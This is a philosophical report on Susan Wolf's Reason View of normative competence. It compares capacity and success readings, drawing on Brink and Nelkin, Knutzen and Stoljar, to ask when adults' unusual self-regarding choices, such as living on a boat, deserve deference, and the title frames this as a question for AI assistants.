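# Two readings of normative competence and how an AI assistant should treat adults' unusual choices

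## The Reason View and its two readings

Normative competence is the ability to recognize the reasons that bear on a choice and to act on them. Philosophers first used the idea to explain when people deserve praise or blame, and some have since used it to explain when a person governs her own life. It also matters for AI assistants, because adults ask them for help with lawful plans that mainly affect themselves but that most people would never adopt, such as giving away an inheritance or leaving a secure job to live on a small boat. If that help is to depend on the person's competence, someone has to decide whether competence means being able to choose well or having actually chosen well. Readers can find support for both answers in the work of the American philosopher Susan Wolf, although she developed her theory, the Reason View, to explain when people are responsible for their actions.

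### The problem Wolf set out to solve

Wolf wanted to know what a person must be like to be responsible for what she does. A worn brake can be responsible for a crash in the sense of causing it, but to blame the driver is to judge the driver herself. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains that Wolf hoped to vindicate this second, "deep" kind of responsibility. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), which grew out of her early papers, she began from cases in which people usually withhold blame, such as hypnosis, kleptomania and action under duress. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of the book, list three conditions that these cases seem to support. The person must control her behaviour. Her will must be intelligent, meaning that relevant considerations can inform and govern it. Her control must also be ultimate, meaning that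 her self determines her will and nothing outside her determines her self.

Wolf called the last condition "autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* points out that this usage is narrower than the common one. Most writers on personal autonomy mean self-government in general, and the rest of this report uses the word in that wider sense, except in the name of the Autonomy View. The trouble comes from requiring ultimate control. If something made the person what she is, her control is not ultimate, and if nothing did, she must somehow be the source of herself, which Wolf thought incoherent. A philosopher who keeps the condition may have to conclude that nobody is responsible for anything, while one who drops it needs another way to explain why the kleptomaniac has an excuse and the ordinary thief does not.

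Those who drop it tend towards what Wolf named the Real Self View. In Harry Frankfurt's version, a person acts freely when she is moved by the desires she wants to be moved by. He called wanting to be moved by a desire a second-order volition. In Gary Watson's version, she acts freely when her values, meaning whatever she thinks good or supported by reason, govern what she does. The view can distinguish the kleptomaniac, who steals against her own deeper attitudes, from the thief, who steals in line with his, without appealing to self-creation. But Watson (1982) pointed out a gap in the approach in *Free Will*, an anthology he edited. The citizens of Brave New World, Aldous Huxley's fictional society of conditioned and contented people, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. Indoctrination seems to need a different treatment from compulsion, and Watson conceded in a footnote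 that the point also counted against his own theory.

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, used a story to expose this gap, and Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, quote it in full. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. He gets a special education, accompanies his father through the day's business and takes him as a model. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to death or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he steps back and asks whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes. JoJo therefore meets every condition of the Real Self View, but Wolf thought it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, since it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

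Wolf argues that JoJo has an excuse because he lacks sanity, in a sense she adapted from criminal law. He cannot tell right from wrong or, more broadly, recognize and appreciate the world for what it is, so he has no means of correcting the values he took from his father. His excuse cannot be that he did not make himself, because on Wolf's account nobody does. She therefore added a sanity condition to the theory she was criticizing. On the resulting Sane Deep Self View, a responsible person can govern her actions by her desires and her desires by her deep self, and her deep self is sane.

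The other way out of the dilemma is to insist on ultimate control, a position Wolf called the Autonomy View. She objected that nobody could have a reason to want what it requires. A person with ultimate control would have to be able to choose on no basis even when a basis is available, since otherwise her reasons would determine her choice. Wolf gave the example of a woman who sees a child drowning and swims out at once. The woman understands the situation so well and is so strongly committed that she could not have stayed on the beach. Being able to stay there for no reason would not make her freer or give her more credit for the rescue.

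### The ability to do the right thing for the right reasons

According to the Reason View, as Wolf stated it in the 1990 book, the freedom that responsibility requires is "the ability (or freedom) to do the right thing for the right reasons". This condition is stricter than the Real Self View's, since JoJo does not meet it, and weaker than the Autonomy View's, since the swimmer does. "Reason" here means whatever faculties help people, in most circumstances, to form true beliefs and good values. Wolf divided the ability into an ability of thought, to know what is true and good, and an ability of execution, to turn that knowledge into action. On her account, a person is able to do something if she has the capacities, skills, talents and knowledge it requires and nothing prevents her from using them. Many people who act badly were therefore able to act well, including Wolf's example of Rose,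 a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers.

Unlike most theories of free will, Wolf's needs a claim about value as well as claims about causes and psychology, because JoJo's defect is a failure to see something that is really there. Her claim about value is modest. Fischer and Ravizza report that it conflicts only with views on which no standard, apart from what people happen to think, makes one set of values better than another. Under what Wolf called Normative Pluralism, Reason constrains a person's values without fixing them completely, so someone who appreciates all the reasons may still have several good options and be free to take any of them. A life that hardly anyone chooses could well be one of the good options, and Wolf's theory gives no weight to a choice's popularity.

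Wolf asked how well a person has to see reasons, and she did not require complete awareness of every one. She wrote that people care about having "enough freedom and responsibility to satisfy the purposes and interests at hand". The standard therefore depends on what the judgement is for, and other philosophers who took up her theory often had a new purpose in mind.

### From blame to deference

Philosophers often call theories of this kind theories of "normative competence". In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace defined the term as the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in the light of them. Russell finds that Wallace and Wolf largely agree on this point, and Wallace's two powers correspond to Wolf's abilities of thought and execution. Paul Benson defended a similar condition on free agency in his early papers. According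 to Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Benson later gave it up and made autonomy depend on attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect. Knutzen also notes that Benson and Wolf had been writing about freedom, and that later writers treated both of their accounts as models for a theory of personal autonomy.

The rival and dominant theories of autonomy are formal views, on which all that counts is how a choice fits the person's own attitudes and reflection. Gerald Dworkin's classic version defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences, in the absence of coercion and manipulation. A formal view may require some rationality, such as the ability to notice when one's beliefs and desires fail to cohere, but it cannot require the ability to recognize reasons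 that hold independently of one's attitudes. Formal views are appealing because people can apply them without deciding what is good for anyone else.

Knutzen thinks that this gives up too much, and one of his arguments moves from responsibility, Wolf's subject, to autonomy. He argues that autonomous people are responsible for their choices, because others think more or less highly of them for how they run their lives, and this would make no sense if they were not responsible. If that is right, and if Wolf is right that a responsible person must be able to recognize and act on real reasons, then an autonomous person must have that ability too. He offers this as a prima facie case, and its first premise is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) begins from the opposite thought, that someone can govern herself without being able to appreciate the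 difference between right and wrong. JoJo seems to do this when he decides where to spend the summer.

The two positions are closer than they look, provided that the relevant reasons change with the choice. Knutzen defines the ability by the norms that apply to the choice. When JoJo signs a death warrant, those norms are moral, and he cannot see them. When he picks a summer house, they are mostly prudential, such as comfort, cost and health, and nothing in the story implies that he is blind to those. The reverse is also possible. A woman with perfect moral sensitivity may be unable, during a severe depression, to see that her own future matters at all. If the question is whether a self-regarding choice deserves deference, Wallace's first power must therefore be a power to grasp prudential reasons, and moral insight is largely irrelevant.

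Prudential reasons are also harder for an outsider to know than moral reasons such as the wrongness of torture, which does not depend on who is asking. Whether someone has good reason to live alone on a boat depends a great deal on whether she likes solitude and cold mornings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the reasons a self-governing person must respond to may rest on her own desires and interests or may have some independent source. The more they rest on her desires, the better placed she usually is to judge them.

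Wolf's finding that JoJo was incompetent spared him blame, but in a dispute over a private choice, the same finding takes away a person's protection against interference. Paternalism, which is interference with someone for her own good, seems wrong at least partly because it violates autonomy. Knutzen borrows Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person to a sovereign state, whose internal affairs are presumptively not for others to meddle in. He reads this presumption as strong but not absolute, and it belongs to competent adults. Someone who judges too many people incompetent when assigning blame is merely lenient, but the same mistake about self-regarding choices leads to overruling people who were entitled to decide.

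### Ability or result

Knutzen's distinction between direct and indirect constraints separates two meanings of normative competence. A direct constraint limits what a person can autonomously choose, while an indirect constraint sets conditions on what she is like but leaves the choice open. He illustrates this with Adam and Eve. Under a direct constraint, they are autonomous only if they don't eat the fruit of one particular tree. Under an indirect constraint, they are autonomous if they can appreciate the reasons that bear on what they do, even if they eat the fruit.

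The capacity reading is an indirect constraint. A person is competent to make a choice if her ability to recognize the reasons for and against it, and to act on them, is above some threshold, and she remains competent when she gets it wrong. The success reading is a direct constraint. A person is competent only if her choices track the good, meaning what there is real reason to choose, whatever she believes about it. Suppose that the woman with the boat has too little reason to go, but understands the costs and could be moved by them. On the capacity reading she is making a competent mistake, while on the success reading the mistake itself shows that she is not competent. A formal theorist would ask only whether she stands behind the plan on reflection, free of coercion and manipulation, even if she were unable to see anything against it.

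Wolf's text supports the capacity reading. She wrote about whether people "possess the ability" to act in accordance with Reason, and about a person's ability to form, assess and revise her values. The example of Rose's evening in front of the television would make no sense if a bad choice proved inability. Knutzen classifies Wolf's theory as indirect, adding that few philosophers defend direct constraints and that he does not find such accounts compelling.

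Wolf's examples, however, encourage readers to judge competence by a person's values and choices. Everyone has values they did not choose and cannot help having, even people raised kindly and sensibly. Faraci and Shoemaker observe that JoJo must therefore be disqualified because his values are mistaken. If two people had equally thorough upbringings and one became decent and the other cruel, only the cruel one would be insane in Wolf's sense. She extended the diagnosis to slaveowners, Nazis and male chauvinists, whom readers identify by their beliefs and actions. Her asymmetry between praise and blame reinforces this reading, because doing the right thing for the right reasons shows that a person has the ability to do so, whereas doing wrong leaves that ability in doubt. Wolf also admitted that it is often uncertain how hard it would have been for someone to act better, which makes it tempting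 to infer the answer from what the person chose.

It should not, and the reactions of JoJo's readers suggest why. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students resisted Wolf's conclusion because they found it very hard to believe that JoJo could not see that torture is wrong. They reluctantly accepted it only after hearing about an island with no links to the outside world and nothing but propaganda at home. The facts about his situation, rather than his terrible values, persuaded them that he was unable to do better. Faraci and Shoemaker then surveyed students at Bowling Green State University, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The mean rating was 5.8 among students who read about a cruel dictator with no stated history, and 4.77 among those who read about the isolated son, who does the same things and endorses them just as firmly. The drop was statistically significant,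 but it still left him more than "somewhat" blameworthy. The comparison is imperfect because the first version calls JoJo himself evil and sadistic, while the second applies those words only to his father. Still, it suggests that people adjust their verdict to what they learn about ability, even when the deeds and values stay the same.

The survey concerned cruelty to others, such as torture, which is clearly bad. With a self-regarding choice, an observer rarely knows as much about the person's history as we know about JoJo's, and may well be wrong that the choice is bad. Anyone who infers inability from an unusual choice is therefore guessing that the choice is bad and then, on that basis, that inability explains it.

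## Competence as an ability above a threshold

On the capacity reading, Wolf's professor Rose is fully competent on the evening she watches television instead of grading papers, and the wasted hours are her own doing. Anyone who says so has to explain in what sense Rose was able to do something she did not do, and how much of that ability a person needs before others should leave her to her own decisions.

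### What being able involves

On Wolf's account of ability, a person can be unable to do something either because she lacks the necessary skills or knowledge or because something prevents her from using them. Someone who never learned chemistry cannot grade chemistry papers because she lacks the knowledge. A chemistry professor with a concussion has the knowledge but cannot use it tonight. Rose has the skills, and nothing like a concussion prevents her from using them.

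It is harder to show that nothing prevented Rose from using her skills. Something presumably caused her to stay on the sofa, and one could say that it also prevented her from working. Wolf answers that Rose would have been unable to do better if her psychology had determined her to do the wrong thing, as a bad upbringing determines the conduct of JoJo's counterpart in the 1990 book. But physical laws do not prevent anyone from doing anything in the way that hypnosis or addiction does, even if those laws fix every event in Rose's brain. Russell reports Wallace's complaint that Wolf counts a condition as preventing someone from using her powers only if it is sufficiently like paralysis or physical constraint. A philosopher who thinks that determinism rules out freedom will ask why physical impossibility is not similar enough. Russell adds that a critic could go further, since facts about Rose's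 psychology that nobody knows, not even Rose, may fully explain why she stayed on the sofa.

Building on Wolf's work, the philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin offer a more practical test in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013). Under this test, a person could have done otherwise if she has the general ability to do so and nothing impairs it in a relevant way at the time. They think a specific impairment or interference threatens responsibility, but the mere fact that an action has causes never does. This doesn't refute determinism, and they don't claim that it does. But an observer can apply the test by looking for something like a fever, a panic attack or a threat, and a dislike of grading would not count.

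### Weak, strong and moderate responsiveness

An unused ability does not show in what a person does, so philosophers describe it by what she would do if things were different. Reasons-responsiveness is the degree to which a person would notice and act on different reasons in a different situation. Fischer and Ravizza developed the idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they distinguished receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, from reactivity, which is choosing in accordance with the reasons one has recognized. The two correspond to Wolf's abilities of thought and execution. Fischer and Ravizza asked how responsive the mechanism behind an action is. Brink and Nelkin adapted the scheme to whole persons because they think that excuses depend on what the person can do, and their version is more useful for deciding whether to defer to somebody.

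Brink and Nelkin define three standards, each in terms of situations in which a person has sufficient reason to do something:

- **Strong responsiveness:** she recognizes the reason and acts on it whenever there is one.
- **Weak responsiveness:** there is at least one such situation in which she recognizes the reason and acts on it.
- **Moderate responsiveness:** she regularly recognizes such reasons and acts on them.

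Suppose Ruth, who is fifty, plans to sell her flat, resign from a secure job and live on a small boat. Suppose also that this is a mistake, though not an obvious one. Now imagine ten variations of her situation, each with one change that gives her sufficient reason to drop the plan.

| What is different | Would she see that she should stay ashore? | Would she stay? |
|---|---|---|
| The only boat she can afford has a rotten hull | Yes | Yes |
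| She needs hospital treatment twice a week | Yes | Yes |
| A trial month aboard makes her seasick every day | Yes | Yes |
| The flat sells for less than the boat costs | Yes | Yes |
| The only harbour with room for her closes in winter | Yes | Yes |
| Arthritis stops her from handling ropes | Yes | Yes |
| Her employer offers her the post she has wanted for years | Yes | No, because she has told everyone that she is leaving |
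| Her savings would run out within two years | Yes | No, because she has fallen in love with the boat |
| Resigning now would cost her most of her pension | No | No |
| She could never afford a home ashore when she is too old to sail | No | No |

Ruth sees the reason in eight variations and acts on it in six. She fails the strong standard, which allows no misses, but her response to the rotten hull is enough to meet the weak one. She probably also meets the moderate standard, since she does both more often than not and for quite different kinds of reasons. This is uncertain because Brink and Nelkin deliberately left the moderate standard vague and gave no number. Her actual plan is a mistake, so it counts as one more miss, but it doesn't change any of these results.

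Strong responsiveness is too strict a standard, since Rose and everyone else who has ever put off a job would fail it. Weak responsiveness is too lenient, because Ruth would meet it even if she ignored everything except a rotten hull, and it would be odd to call her able to judge her own move because of that one case. Brink and Nelkin therefore place the threshold somewhere in what they call "the gap between always and once".

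They also suggest sorting the variations by the kind of reason at stake. Ruth's total doesn't show that both of the reasons she fails to see concern her old age. Two misses are weak evidence, but if the pattern held over many more variations, she would be a good judge of boats, harbours and her present health and a poor judge of anything twenty years away. That weakness is irrelevant if the problem with her plan is that she will hate the winters, but if the problem is her pension, she may lack the ability that this choice requires. She may also just not have looked at the pension figures. If she would change her mind once a friend went through them with her, she is able to see the reason.

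To fill in such a table, an observer has to know which reasons are sufficient. He can do this without reaching the verdict on Ruth's way of life that the success reading requires, by picking variations that nobody disputes. For example, one can agree that a rotten hull is a reason to stay ashore without having any opinion on whether living afloat is a good idea. The job offer is a less suitable test because a sensible person might turn down a promotion for a boat. An observer who counted Ruth's refusal as a failure might only be recording his own preference for promotions.

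### Why a bad choice is no proof of incompetence

Brink and Nelkin insist that responsibility depends on having the ability, not on using it well. If people were competent only when they used it well, no wrongdoer would be competent, because everyone who does wrong has failed either to recognize a reason or to act on one. Since a lack of competence excuses, every wrongdoer would be excused. Yet people do blame those who do wrong willfully, and they blame the weak-willed, who know better and give in. Brink and Nelkin connect this with an objection that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised against Kant. If autonomy consists in conforming to the principles of practical reason, only upright conduct is autonomous and no criminal is responsible for his crime. They propose defining autonomy as the capacity to conform to those principles.

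This argument rests on the practice of blaming people, and nobody is proposing to blame Ruth. Someone who favours the success reading for private choices could accept everything Brink and Nelkin say about criminals and still hold that Ruth loses the right to decide because of her mistake. Private choices therefore need a separate argument. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) observes that ability-based theories are far better developed for moral responsibility than for personal autonomy.

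In his article on formal views, Knutzen assumes that paternalism is presumptively wrong at least partly because it conflicts with autonomy. Paternalists generally interfere because they think someone is choosing badly. If bad choices could never be autonomous, stopping one would never conflict with autonomy, and this objection to paternalism would apply only when the paternalist had misjudged what was good. Knutzen notes that many people think an interfering friend can wrong someone even when the friend does know better. If they are right, some bad choices are autonomous, and autonomy cannot consist in using one's ability well.

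Knutzen argues that the right to decide therefore depends on having the ability, not on exercising it, so it does not require choosing well. His examples are people who smoke or climb dangerous mountains knowing the risks. Because they can appreciate the reasons for and against, they have a kind of control over what they do that makes it appropriate to let them live with the results. He compares two descriptions of a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. In one she has a settled outlook that is truly her own, and in the other she is sensitive to the considerations that bear on the activity. He expects readers to agree that the second gives her a stronger claim to be left alone. This is also why he thinks formal views protect people on the wrong grounds. But he suggests that the right may cover bad choices only up to a point.

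Knutzen argues that an ability deserves protection even while its owner is misusing it. He grants that an unused ability is not worth much in itself, but thinks it is valuable in the way an opportunity is. It makes a person responsible for her life and so opens up kinds of value that she could not otherwise reach, and there is often reason to give people opportunities that they may waste. This explains why it is good for Ruth to be competent. It explains less well why nobody should stop her on one occasion, since a relative who blocked the purchase of the boat would leave her ability intact. Knutzen's case therefore depends more on the argument from responsibility, which is also insufficient by itself. Even if Ruth could fairly be left to bear the consequences of her mistake, it does not follow that sparing her those consequences would wrong her. To support that further claim, Knutzen relies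 on Feinberg's comparison of a person to a sovereign state.

### When panic or depression gets in the way

In two of the variations, Ruth sees the reason and ignores it, once from pride and once from infatuation. Other people also fail to act on reasons they see, but from very different causes. Brink and Nelkin take an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which an agoraphobe misses his daughter's wedding because he is afraid to go out, although he would leave if the house were on fire. Such a man might see ten good reasons to go out and act on only one of them.

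He could count as responsible by Fischer and Ravizza's own standard, which requires moderate receptivity to reasons but only weak reactivity to them. They defend this combination by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that acting on a reason in one case shows that a person can act on reasons in any case. Stephen Morse, a theorist of criminal law, argued similarly that an addict's craving is not irresistible, because the addict would resist it with a gun to his head. Kant had earlier made the point about lust, which he thought a man would control if he were to be hanged for indulging it.

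Brink and Nelkin reply that if one success proves a general power to act, one success should also prove a general power to recognize reasons, which neither Morse nor Fischer and Ravizza accept. They add that nothing in psychology requires the assumption that a person who can master her fear in one extreme situation can master it in ordinary ones. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), Mele had also found the weak condition inadequate when he reviewed Fischer and Ravizza's book. Brink and Nelkin conclude that competence requires more than weak responsiveness, both in recognizing reasons and in acting on them. They suggest that, to find out whether fear has disabled someone, it may be best to look only at situations in which she faces fears of similar kind and strength, which excludes the burning house.

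The weak standard counts the agoraphobe as competent, which is harsh when the question is blame, because he is then accountable for missing the wedding, but lenient when the question is deference, because others should then not interfere. If he judges that he ought to be at the wedding, though, leaving him alone does not serve that judgement, and a friend who helps him to the door is not overruling it. This is a reason not to bring the weak standard back, even for someone who wants to protect private choices. When something blocks only a person's ability to act, others can still ask her what she thinks she should do. Asking helps less when her ability to see reasons is blocked, since she is unlikely to report a reason that she cannot see.

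Depression can impair either the ability to recognize reasons or the ability to act on them. Brink and Nelkin list it among the obstacles to acting, because its listlessness or apathy can produce systematic weakness of will. A depressed man may know that he should open the letters from his bank and still not open them. They also point out that missing emotions can impair recognition, as when a lack of empathy makes it hard or impossible to see that an act injures someone. The same can plausibly happen with prudential reasons. A person who cannot care about next year may be unable to see why she should not give away everything she will need to live on.

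A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks competence. Morse argued that a mental abnormality is evidence about what causes an urge but not, by itself, about what the person can do, and Brink and Nelkin agree. They also use Mele's distinction between conquering a desire and circumventing it. One alcoholic conquers the craving by resisting it, while another circumvents it by throwing out his drink and no longer meeting his old companions in bars. An urge or fear disables someone only if she can neither conquer nor circumvent it. Many people who would fail a test of willpower at a bad moment are competent because they have planned for that moment.

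Morse also objected that nobody can tell an urge that a person could not resist from one that the person did not resist. Brink and Nelkin answer that this is a problem about evidence and does not affect what competence is. The same problem arises for recognition, where one has to distinguish someone who cannot see a reason from someone who has not paid attention. They think the problem is hard but can be overcome, and mention skin-conductance tests of empathy as one source of evidence. Their answer is enough to defend the concept, but it is less helpful to someone who has to judge a stranger's private decision and knows little except what the stranger has decided.

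### General ability and ability on the occasion

People can also lose the use of an ability temporarily, or for only one kind of decision. Brink and Nelkin distinguish impairments by scope and duration. A phobia may last for life and affect very few choices, whereas delirium from dehydration may affect nearly every choice and be gone in a day. Depression can affect many choices and still be temporary. On the capacity reading, then, it is rarely fair to call an adult "incompetent" without saying for which decisions, and when. If Ruth signed the sale of her flat while delirious, a two-day delay would protect her, and her general record in the ten variations would be no reason to hold her to the signature.

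Knutzen prefers "normative capacity" to "normative competence" because "competence" suggests something stable and wholly inside the person, while autonomy may plausibly depend on whether she can use the ability on a given occasion. Outside pressure can stop her from using it. Brink and Nelkin classify coercion and duress separately, under situational control. A man who drives a getaway car because robbers have threatened his family is entirely competent, but he lacks a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. If a creditor's threats drove Ruth out of her flat, her choice would not deserve the usual deference, even though her judgement would be sound.

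A person who lacks information is harder to classify. In an example from John Stuart Mill that Knutzen discusses, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Stopping him is easier to justify than stopping a man who knows the danger and intends to cross anyway. The ignorant man's judgement may be excellent, but on Wolf's analysis he might still count as unable to choose rightly, because she includes knowledge among the requirements for ability. His case is harder to explain with theories that cover only capacities. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) raises a related objection to Brink's later work, arguing that a theory of normative competence cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. For private choices, the practical answer is fairly clear whichever theory is right, since somebody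 can tell the man about the bridge and then let him decide.

### Degrees of ability and equal rights

Knutzen uses the example of information to explain how autonomy can have a threshold and still come in degrees. A person must understand a certain amount to make a choice autonomously at all, and beyond that she can be more or less autonomous. Columbus was badly informed when he sailed west. Better maps might have made him more autonomous, but it would be strange to deny that the decision was his own. Knutzen treats the ability to recognize and act on reasons the same way.

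The threshold may differ between decisions. Brink and Nelkin consider a version of their theory in which responsibility may require less ability when the wrong is obvious, as in an assault, and more when the issues are unclear or the pressure is great. By the same logic, judging a pension scheme takes much more ability than judging a rotten hull, so Ruth could be above the threshold for the hull and below it for the pension scheme.

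If ability comes in degrees, however, protection from interference may have to as well. John Christman, who defends a formal view of autonomy, raised this as an objection to theories like Wolf's. As Knutzen reports it, he worries that they suggest a "sliding-scale" on which more competent people get more protection. If Ruth would respond well in six variations out of ten and her neighbour in nine, the neighbour would have a stronger right to make her own mistakes. Officials or relatives would have a reason to measure everyone's judgement, and the least able adults, who may already have the least say over their lives, would get the least protection.

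The theory's own supporters make this worry harder to dismiss. Brink and Nelkin hold that responsibility is a matter of degree because its components are, and that in an ideal world criminal verdicts might reflect those degrees instead of being limited to guilty or not guilty. Knutzen writes that paternalism becomes harder to justify as responsibility increases. If that is true at every level of responsibility, Christman's sliding scale follows.

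Knutzen replies that the right to decide depends on reaching a threshold of competence, not on how far above it someone is, and that his theory doesn't require a high threshold. The lower the threshold, the fewer adults fall below it, and the closer the theory comes to how liberal societies already treat people. He points out that anyone who believes in human equality has to ignore some differences above a threshold, because people differ in many morally relevant respects and egalitarians still treat them as equals once they have enough of whatever matters. He adds, drawing on Ian Carter, that there may be moral reasons not to look closely at how competent someone is. He does not claim to have shown that his theory is fully compatible with liberalism.

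The low threshold deals well with the fear that many adults would lose their rights altogether. It does not explain why differences above the line should stop counting, and the comparison with equality shows only that other theories share the problem. Part of the explanation may be that a right to decide cannot be divided in the way a punishment can. A judge can halve a sentence to match a partial excuse, but Ruth either sells her flat or keeps it. Even so, interference comes in degrees, from an awkward question to a flat refusal, and a defender of the sliding scale could match the strength of the interference to the weakness of the judgement. A low threshold also means that some people just above it will ruin themselves while others stand by. How low to set it therefore depends partly on a moral decision about which mistakes are worse, not only on facts about human ability.

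Knutzen grants that someone who believes most adults are incompetent most of the time should in principle accept far more paternalism than liberal societies allow, since those adults would be much like children in this respect. He concedes that people's actual abilities may often be fragile and that the usual picture of responsible adults may be somewhat idealized. One defence he suggests for acting on that picture anyway is that people may develop the ability to run their own lives partly because others treat them as though they already had it.

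## Competence as choosing what is good

Defenders of the capacity reading have to set a threshold that they cannot locate exactly, and then let people above it make avoidable mistakes. The success reading would avoid both difficulties by defining competence as choosing well. But "choosing well" can refer to a single choice, to a person's choices over many years, or to the values behind those choices, so the success reading has three versions.

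### One choice, many choices or the values behind them

In the simplest version, we judge each choice by itself. Ruth's plan is a mistake, so she would count as incompetent to make it, even if all her other decisions had been excellent. People who are merely lucky would also count as competent. Suppose Ruth's neighbour sells his flat because of a coin toss, and selling happens to be what he has most reason to do. He has chosen well, but few people would trust him with the next decision. Wolf would not count his choice as a success either, because he did not make it for the right reasons.

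Robert Nozick found a way to exclude luck while still judging by success. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued that a person knows something when her belief tracks the truth, meaning that the belief is true, she would not hold it if it were false, and she would hold it if it were true. He thought that an action could track what is best in a similar way, meaning that the person does what is best, she would not do it if it were not best, and she would do it if it were. Ruth's neighbour fails this test because he would have sold whenever the coin came up heads, even if selling had been a terrible idea.

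Taken strictly, tracking is about as demanding as strong reasons-responsiveness, and hardly anyone achieves it. Nozick was also discussing free will, not when to overrule people, and he opposed paternalism. Anyone turning his idea into a test of competence would have to relax it and ask whether a person's choices are usually good, and the natural evidence for that is her record. If Ruth has managed her money, work and health sensibly for thirty years, she could be competent to choose the boat even though that choice is a mistake.

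The relaxed test resembles moderate responsiveness, but a record contains only what a person has done. A smoker who knows the risks and is able to stop has a bad record with tobacco but is still competent on the capacity reading. The difference is easy to miss because philosophers use "track" for both the record and the capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, for example, attributes to Wolf the view that an autonomous person has the capacity to track objective moral reasons, which someone with a poor record can still have.

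The third version assesses competence by what the person cares about rather than by the choices themselves. If Ruth is right to value independence but gets the mooring fees wrong, she has made an error of fact and remains competent. A man who believes that his worth as a human being depends on his salary is incompetent wherever that belief guides him, even when working late happens to be sensible. This version has the most developed defence, by the philosopher Natalie Stoljar.

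### Stoljar's argument about false norms

Stoljar started from Paul Benson's early account of normative competence, which defined it as a person's ability to be aware of the standards that apply to her conduct, appreciate them and use them to evaluate her options. Unlike Wolf, Benson did not require these standards to be objectively correct. They come from the people and institutions in her life, such as her family, friends and workplace.

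One of Benson's examples is a problem for this account. An eighteen-year-old student does well at college, has many friends and leads an active life, but she feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. She has absorbed the idea that beauty is part of a person's worth, and she applies it skilfully. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she is therefore competent by the standards around her. Judging her incompetent would require some other standard, and it is not clear where Benson could get one.

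In a 2000 article, Stoljar answered that some of these norms are false. In *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, Lee (2022) explains how Stoljar applied this to *Taking Chances*, Kristin Luker's study of women who had abortions after unwanted pregnancies. The women had access to contraception and knew how to use it. Luker argued that they had behaved rationally, by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of contraception and deciding to risk going without it. But in interviews, some cited norms such as that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, or that bearing children makes her more worthy as a woman.

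Stoljar thought that these women would pass every test a formal view could set, including coherence, self-knowledge and endorsement, but that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. She called this the "feminist intuition" and appealed to normative competence to explain it. She argued that women who think motherhood makes them worthier believe something false and, because they have internalized the norm, "do not have the capacity to perceive it as false".

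Only the second of these claims is about ability rather than content, so only the second would matter on the capacity reading. It needs separate evidence about whether a woman who holds the norm would begin to doubt it if a friend questioned it, or if she came to admire women without children. Internalization may make doubt difficult, but people do give up norms they grew up with. Benson recommended consciousness-raising groups, in which women develop alternative norms together. Diana Meyers, who defends a formal view, describes education programmes about female genital cutting in which women imagined the lives of others who share their religion but not their culture. Such efforts could hardly succeed if the participants were unable to see anything wrong with the norms they had absorbed.

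Two women with equally strict upbringings might learn opposite views, one that motherhood makes a woman worthier and the other that it does not, and neither could now be argued out of her belief. On Stoljar's account, only the first woman lacks competence. Since their minds are equally closed, the difference must be that the second woman's belief is true. Lee accordingly describes Stoljar's normative competence as a skill that requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection, and classifies the theory as "strongly substantive", meaning that autonomy depends on external standards. The encyclopedia reserves that label for theories that directly limit what a person can autonomously want, and does not apply it to theories of normative competence, because competence is a capacity. Stoljar's theory partly fits both classifications, because she treats competence as an ability but also requires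 true beliefs.

The argument also depends on knowing what the women believed. Lee reports an objection by Elizabeth Sperry, who thinks Stoljar's kind of theory denies people's autonomy "without sufficient investigation". In the 1960s, women had powerful economic and social reasons to marry, and they had to deal with what men valued. A woman could take a risk because she knew that men wanted proof of fertility, without believing that fertility made her worth more. Another of Luker's interviewees had stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry interprets as a protest against the norms. Lee agrees that some of the women may not have internalized the norms, but thinks others probably had.

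Lee's own objection concerns the people who benefit from the norms. She borrows from Meyers the figure of a "macho male" who thinks he should overpower his wife, beats her to remind her of her place and respects himself for it. He has absorbed a false norm so thoroughly that he cannot see his own cruelty. By Stoljar's standard he is no more autonomous than the women in Luker's study, and Lee finds this implausible. She argues that he is more autonomous than they are, and more liable for what he does, because his social position gives him prospects and options that they lack.

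The part of this objection that concerns blame matters less for private choices. Nobody has to defer to a man who beats his wife, whether or not he is autonomous. But his case shows how many people the third version would disqualify. Snobbery, vanity and the belief that one's worth depends on a salary are false values too, and most adults have at least one. A supporter of the third version must either accept that few people are competent in every part of their lives or explain why only oppressive norms disqualify people.

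### What Wolf's asymmetry can support

Wolf's work supports the success reading more than Stoljar's does, although Wolf did not hold it. In her 1980 article *Asymmetrical Freedom*, she argued that someone who does wrong is blameworthy only if she could have done right, but someone who does right for the right reasons is praiseworthy even if she could not have done otherwise. In *Freedom and Reason*, Allen discusses Wolf's example of generosity. A man who gives only to please his mother earns no credit. Another man has seen how good generosity is and is now so committed to it that he cannot act otherwise. Wolf thought it would be absurd to call him unfree, since people admire someone who is "incapable of hurting a fly".

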